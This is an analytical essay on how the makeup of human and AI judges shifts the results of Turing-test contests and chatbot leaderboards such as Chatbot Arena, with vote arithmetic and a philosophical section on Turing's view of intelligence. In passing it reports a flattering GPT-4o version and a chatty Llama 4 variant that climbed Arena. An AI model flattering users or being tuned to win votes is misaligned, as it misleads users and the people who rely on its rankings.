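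The models failed partly because they often judged proposals by how well each one answered the original question, although they had the same instructions as the researchers not to focus on that. Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from those 18 pairs, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but the models also mentioned the question much more often in their written explanations when both proposals answered it.

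A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or help to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote little and could not search the web. This is a fair objection to reading the scores as a limit on what people or models can do. It matters less to a developer who wants to know whether a quick AI verdict can replace a quick human one, which is close to what the test compared.

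### What each kind of judge costs

The scoring and discussion for *TASTE* took about 90 hours of researchers' time and yielded 92 usable pairs, or roughly an hour per pair. Most fields have few people who could do this work, and those people are busy. The ten researchers may also share the habits of one community. They came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, and Baig and colleagues acknowledge that other safety researchers might have different preferences.

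HUMAINE's judges were much cheaper. A typical session lasted 15 minutes and cost £2.25 in pay, or about £54,000 for some 24,000 comparisons. A sample of this size can show how opinion divides among a country's adults, which ten experts could not. But a sample that matches the census by age can still differ from the public in what it asks. HUMAINE's participants talked to the models because Prolific was paying them to. Although they chose their own topics, most asked for information, and only 2.4 per cent of the conversations were about technical assistance. On Showdown, where people used the models for their own purposes, coding alone made up 12.4 per cent of the prompts.

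Showdown shows that people will vote on their own prompts without pay, but those who do are younger and better educated. Weighting could correct for age, but only if enough older people take part. If only a few do, and they are unusually keen on AI, giving their votes more weight would make the ranking reflect the views of older AI enthusiasts rather than older people in general.

AI judges cost the least per verdict, but their mistakes are the most alike. When many people misjudge an answer, they do so for different reasons, and some of their errors cancel out. One model repeats the same bias in every verdict, so collecting more verdicts shrinks the margin of error without reducing the bias. That bias is more dangerous if a developer also trains a model on the verdicts, as OpenAI did with users' approval of GPT-4o.

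An organiser can limit this risk by having experts recheck a random sample of the AI judge's decisions, but the sample has to be large. Experts would need to recheck about 300 pairs to show reliably that a judge which agrees with them 70 per cent of the time falls short of a 77 per cent standard. At about an hour per pair, the rate in *TASTE*, this would take some 300 hours of experts' time for a single field.

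## What the contests and the leaderboards share and where they differ

Results in both the contests and the leaderboards changed with the judges' expertise, expectations and response to personality. Organisers have argued most about expertise. Some kept experts out and others sought them, usually without measuring how much difference expertise made.

### Which kinds of expertise helped

| Judges | Task | Result |
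|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists, 1972 | Tell PARRY from a patient | 51% right |
| Computer scientists, 1972 | Tell PARRY from a patient | 48% right |
| Computer experts, Boston 1991 | Tell programs from people | Said they knew almost at once, but none served as a judge |
| Three philosophers, Reading 2008 | Tell programs from people | Said they knew at once, but were under 56% right |
| People who said they knew about language models | Tell models from people | More accurate in 2023, but not in later studies |
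| People who often write with language models, 2025 | Tell AI articles from human ones | Majority of five wrong about one article in 300 |
| AI safety researchers, 2026 | Choose the better research proposal | Two researchers agreed 53% of the time before discussion |

The most accurate judges had practice with what they had to recognise. People who write with chatbots every day know how a chatbot's prose sounds. The science writer who identified Elbot as a program at the Royal Society had heard its stock answer before. One Boston judge learned during the afternoon to spot the programs by their repetitions.

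Knowledge of a neighbouring subject helped less, most clearly in the case of psychiatrists. Colby and Hilf note that psychiatrists often disagree about diagnoses, but that paranoia was an exception. Randomly chosen psychiatrists who read short transcripts of typed interviews largely agreed on which of two patients was more paranoid. But psychiatrists who read the same kind of transcript did no better than chance when asked which patient was a program. The program, PARRY, displayed the paranoia they had been trained to recognise.

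Nobody in Boston tested the experts' claim, which Shieber repeats. At Reading, the nine tests that Shah and Warwick count for the philosophers were too few to settle the matter. At Bletchley Park in 2012, Shah and colleagues recruited judges of many ages and levels of expertise because some people are easier to deceive than others. Their paper gives only the combined results, so it doesn't show whether the experts were harder to deceive.

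Experts and other leaderboard voters often prefer different models, but this doesn't show that the experts are right. The experts in Chatbot Arena's 2024 check were graduate students who had a search engine and several minutes for each pair of answers. Ordinary voters with the same time and tools might have caught many of the same factual errors. On Scale AI's leaderboard, software engineers favoured Claude models for coding more than other voters did, but someone would have to run the code to find out whether the engineers had chosen better.

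### Expectations, manner and scoring

Judges' expectations changed what they counted as evidence. Cynthia Clay's knowledge of Shakespeare made her seem like a machine in 1991, while some judges in 2025 took ELIZA for a person because they thought an AI would never be so rude. On Chatbot Arena, voters became more willing to call both answers bad even when the models had not changed.

Side-by-side comparison can cancel out a judge's general strictness or gullibility, but not a fixed belief about machines. A judge who thinks machines are always polite will favour the ruder party no matter how many comparisons the organiser arranges.

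A model's conversational style had large effects in both settings. A persona prompt doubled the rate at which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human. A chatty version of Llama 4 reached second place on Chatbot Arena, while the version Meta released ranked far lower.

The organiser's scoring rule can matter as much as any of this. In 2014, the same 30 conversations gave Eugene Goostman a score of 20, 33 or 43 per cent, depending on how one counted the unsure verdicts and the judges' mistakes about people. On Chatbot Arena, correcting the same votes for style moved Grok-2-mini from sixth place to 18th.

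### A ranking that changes when neither model does

A simple calculation shows how the mix of judges enters a score. Suppose that two groups vote on models A and B, and that each group has a stable preference. A's overall win rate is then:

win rate = (experts' share of votes × A's win rate among experts) + (others' share × A's win rate among others)

Suppose experts choose model A over model B 70 per cent of the time, and everybody else chooses it 40 per cent of the time. If experts cast 30 per cent of the votes, A wins 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.49, or 49 per cent, and trails by about 7 points on Arena's scale. If experts cast 40 per cent instead, with the models and every voter's preferences unchanged, A wins 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.52, or 52 per cent, and leads by about 14 points.

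| Experts' share of votes | A's win rate | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | −70 |
| 20% | 46% | −28 |
| 30% | 49% | −7 |
| 40% | 52% | +14 |
| 50% | 55% | +35 |
| 100% | 70% | +147 |

The lead changes when experts cast exactly a third of the votes. The formula uses each group's share of the votes, not its share of the voters, so a few enthusiasts who vote often can shift the result as much as a crowd of newcomers.

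Collecting more votes doesn't help with this. With 1,000 independent votes, the 95 per cent margin of error on A's win rate is about 3 percentage points, or 22 points on Arena's scale, which is too wide to establish which model is ahead with either mix of voters. With 100,000 votes, the margin shrinks to about 0.3 percentage points, or 2 points on the scale. A would then be behind on the site with 30 per cent experts and ahead on the site with 40 per cent, both with high statistical confidence, because the two groups of voters prefer different models.

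Most gaps that researchers have measured between groups are smaller than 30 percentage points. On Scale AI's leaderboard, one profession typically differed from the average voter by about two votes in 100. If that profession's share of the votes rose by ten percentage points, a model's score would move by about 1.4 points. Arena's expert ranking suggests a larger effect. Claude Opus 4.5 should win 49 per cent of its battles with Grok 4.1 according to the general ranking and 65 per cent according to the expert one. If the voters caused that whole difference, raising the experts' share by ten percentage points would move a score by about 11 points, more than the seven that separated first from second place in November 2026. The true figure is probably lower, because the experts' prompts were also harder.

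The same arithmetic applies to a Turing test. In the three-party experiment, undergraduates took LLaMa with a persona for the human 45 per cent of the time, and Prolific workers 65 per cent. Slightly more than half the games were on Prolific, and the combined figure was 56 per cent. If undergraduates had judged four-fifths of the games, it would have been 49 per cent, and LLaMa would have fallen just short of winning half. (The hidden humans also differed between the two groups, so the judges may not have caused the whole gap.)

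### What organisers could report about their judges

Results for each group of judges would be the most useful addition. A reader who knows that A wins 70 per cent of the time among experts and 40 per cent among others can work out its win rate for any mix of the two. For a company where four in five users are experts, that rate would be 64 per cent. The overall figure of 49 per cent would have led the company to choose the wrong model. HUMAINE and Showdown already publish some results by group, and readers also need the number of votes behind each result.

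Organisers should also report how often judges agree about the same conversation or pair of answers, along with the agreement expected by chance. Judges can agree and still be wrong, as the psychiatrists showed, but if agreement is low, another panel might well decide differently.

The least common measurement is the repeat judgment, in which the same person judges the same pair again after a delay, preferably with the answers in the opposite order. It separates differences in taste from carelessness. Suppose voters mistakenly choose the answer they like less one time in ten. A voter who judges a pair twice will then give the same verdict 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and two voters with identical tastes will agree just as often. If different voters agree only 60 per cent of the time, their tastes must differ on about a third of the pairs. But voters with identical tastes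 who make mistakes 28 per cent of the time would also agree on 60 per cent of pairs, so without repeat judgments nobody could tell the two groups apart. Better instructions might reduce carelessness, but voters with different tastes need separate rankings.

A contest with very few judges can't measure how much its results depend on who the judges are. In 2009, according to Shah and Warwick, a single judge assessed 20 programs in the Chatterbox Challenge, an online chatbot contest that gave full marks for answers that were both correct and creative. Nobody could tell from those scores how much they depended on that judge's sense of humour.

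### No unmasking and no right answer

Judges in a Turing test try to identify the machine, and they can be wrong in public. *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* draws on the early Loebner contests to argue that judges were extremely suspicious and would rather mistake a person for a machine than a machine for a person. The 1993 contest fits this description, but the Boston contest does not, because judges there made both mistakes at about the same rate. However strong this suspicion is, it has no role on a leaderboard, where both parties are models and everyone knows it.

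Voters' questions differ from judges' questions for the same reason. A contest judge may ask how many left hands someone has, while a leaderboard voter usually asks for something they want. Ordinary requests are better evidence of how a model will do in ordinary use, but worse at exposing a weakness that can go unnoticed in a short exchange.

Researchers can also study the mistakes judges make in a Turing test. *Human misidentification in Turing tests* examines transcripts from Bletchley Park in which judges took people for machines, and looks for the questioning strategies that misled them. Researchers can't study Arena votes in quite this way, because a vote for an answer with a factual error may not be a mistake. The voter may have noticed the error and still preferred the rest of the answer.

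The difference in numbers is enormous. Each program at the Royal Society in 2014 had 30 tests, so its result was uncertain by more than 15 percentage points in either direction. Arena's text leaderboard had an average of about 43,000 votes for each model in November 2026, which reduces the uncertainty to about half a percentage point. (A near tie is still fragile: removing two votes out of 57,477 was enough to change the leader in one Arena dataset.)

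The choice of judges becomes a more important source of uncertainty as the number of votes grows. Chance could explain part of the disagreement between the two small panels at Exeter in 2011. When a leaderboard has tens of thousands of votes per model, chance explains very little, and most of the remaining doubt is about who voted and what they asked.

### Is it a defect that the result depends on the judge?

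Critics of the Turing test have long considered its dependence on judges a flaw. Shah and Warwick quote Ford, Glymour and Hayes, who called it "a poorly designed experiment, depending entirely on the competence of the judge". A thermometer that gave a different temperature depending on who read it would be faulty, but Turing's own account of intelligence gives a reason to doubt that the test should be compared to a thermometer.

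Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, points to a passage that most discussions overlook, in which Turing calls intelligence an "emotional concept". Turing writes in this passage, from his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, or see little plan behind it, we are hardly tempted to think it intelligent. So one person may see intelligence in an object while another, who has "found out the rules of its behaviour", does not.

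Turing describes the earliest version of the imitation game, which uses chess. A rather poor player acts as the judge and plays against either another poor player or a "paper machine", a person who follows written rules exactly as a computer would. The judge may find it quite difficult to tell which opponent it is. Turing had tried something like this himself. A strong player acting as the judge might well have worked out the rules behind the machine's moves.

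On Proudfoot's reading of Turing, intelligence is a response-dependent concept, and colour is the usual example of one. Many philosophers hold that a tomato is red if it looks red to people with normal sight in good light, so the observer's response is part of what being red means. *An Analysis of Turing’s Criterion for ‘Thinking’* states the corresponding rule: a computer thinks if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an imitation game with no restrictions on topic. The words "in the actual world" exclude merely imaginable machines, such as one with a stored reply to every possible conversation. The rule gives only a sufficient condition, so a thinking machine could fail the test.

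In her encyclopedia entry, Proudfoot contrasts this reading with two others. On the behaviourist view, thinking is nothing more than behaving as if one thinks. On the inductive view, doing well in the game is evidence of what is happening inside the machine. Both views treat the judge as a rather poor measuring instrument. Proudfoot's reading has the advantage of explaining why Turing used a judge rather than simply giving the machine a set of tasks.

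If Proudfoot is right, the Turing test depends on its judge by design. But her reading doesn't make every judge's opinion equally good, and Turing thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think by a Gallup poll. On her reading, the interrogator must be average, and the game hides the machine and compares it with a person to reduce the effect of individual biases.

The contests' results complicate the comparison with colour. People with normal sight nearly always agree that a ripe tomato is red, but people who read transcripts of Turing tests agreed with the original judge only 68 per cent of the time. An average interrogator's response is therefore a rate, such as the 73 per cent of the time that interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with a persona to be human, and the rate depends on whom the organiser counts as average.

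That experiment nearly satisfies Proudfoot's rule, since the judges were not chosen for expertise and could raise any topic. But she also requires the machine to fool judges at least as often as a man does when he imitates a woman, and nobody ran that comparison. The same model won only 36 per cent of its games without the persona. Under her rule, failure doesn't prove that a machine can't think, but it would be strange if adding a persona paragraph about slang and shyness were enough to establish that it can.

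In *Deceptive Appearances*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler (2020) accepts that Turing thought of intelligence as response-dependent, but objects to letting the average judge decide whether a machine is intelligent. He imagines an AI expert who understands a program well enough to predict it and so refuses to call it intelligent. Turing would have thought her mistaken. He remarked in 1952 that once people can see cause and effect at work in a brain, they dismiss it as "unimaginative donkey work". Wheeler says that on Proudfoot's reading of Turing, the expert is wrong simply because she disagrees with a novice, which seems a poor reason.

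Wheeler proposes that the judges' response only provisionally settles whether a machine is intelligent. People first identified water by its look, feel and taste, but once chemists found that it was H2O, a liquid that merely resembled water no longer counted as water. Similarly, a judge who finds a machine intelligent assumes that the right kind of computation is happening inside it, and we can withdraw the verdict if it isn't. Wheeler calls the mistaken cases "fool's gold".

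The contests supply good examples of fool's gold, programs that seem intelligent but aren't. Psychiatrists did no better than chance at telling patients from a version of PARRY that chose its replies at random. Anybody who looked inside that program would stop calling it intelligent. Wheeler's account handles such cases better than Proudfoot's, but it relies on a final check of how the program works, and nobody has established which kind of computation amounts to intelligence. For now, that check works only for programs as simple as these.

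### When user satisfaction is the right measure

Leaderboards are easier to defend in this way. If the question is which answer users like better, their response is what the leaderboard should measure, and there is no hidden fact to discover. Similarly, a joke succeeds if most people find it funny. When younger and older voters prefer different models, the difference is a finding about what people want.

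This defence needs the same limit as Proudfoot's, because a satisfaction score only measures the satisfaction of particular people. A Gallup poll tries to sample the public, whereas an open leaderboard counts whoever visits. Contest organisers have also chosen judges for reasons other than how well they represent the average interrogator. Loebner liked journalists partly because they have "the power of publicity and the need for a story". An organiser who defends a score as a measure of user satisfaction should therefore be able to say which users it represents.

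The timing of a vote also matters, as the flattering version of GPT-4o showed. A vote taken after a week of use would still depend on the judges, but it would measure satisfaction better.

For other uses, even a perfect measure of satisfaction would be the wrong one. Suppose two models answer questions about drug doses. Model A is right 80 per cent of the time and model B 95 per cent, but 60 per cent of users prefer A because its answers are warmer. A would lead by 70 points on Arena's scale and give a wrong dose four times as often. A different crowd might reverse the ranking, but the error rates would stay the same. A hospital should check the doses first, then ask patients which of the correct answers they found easier to follow. Patients are the right judges of that second question, because a correct answer that they misunderstand can still harm them.

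A bank that tests whether its staff can spot chatbots also needs correct verdicts, but dependence on the judges is useful in that test because the judges are the staff, and the bank wants to know their error rate.

Research proposals are harder to judge, because correctness matters but nobody can check it at the time. If somebody carries out both proposals, the results may eventually show which was better. Until then an organiser has only the experts' opinions, and these conflict so often that the choice of expert could easily decide which project gets the money.
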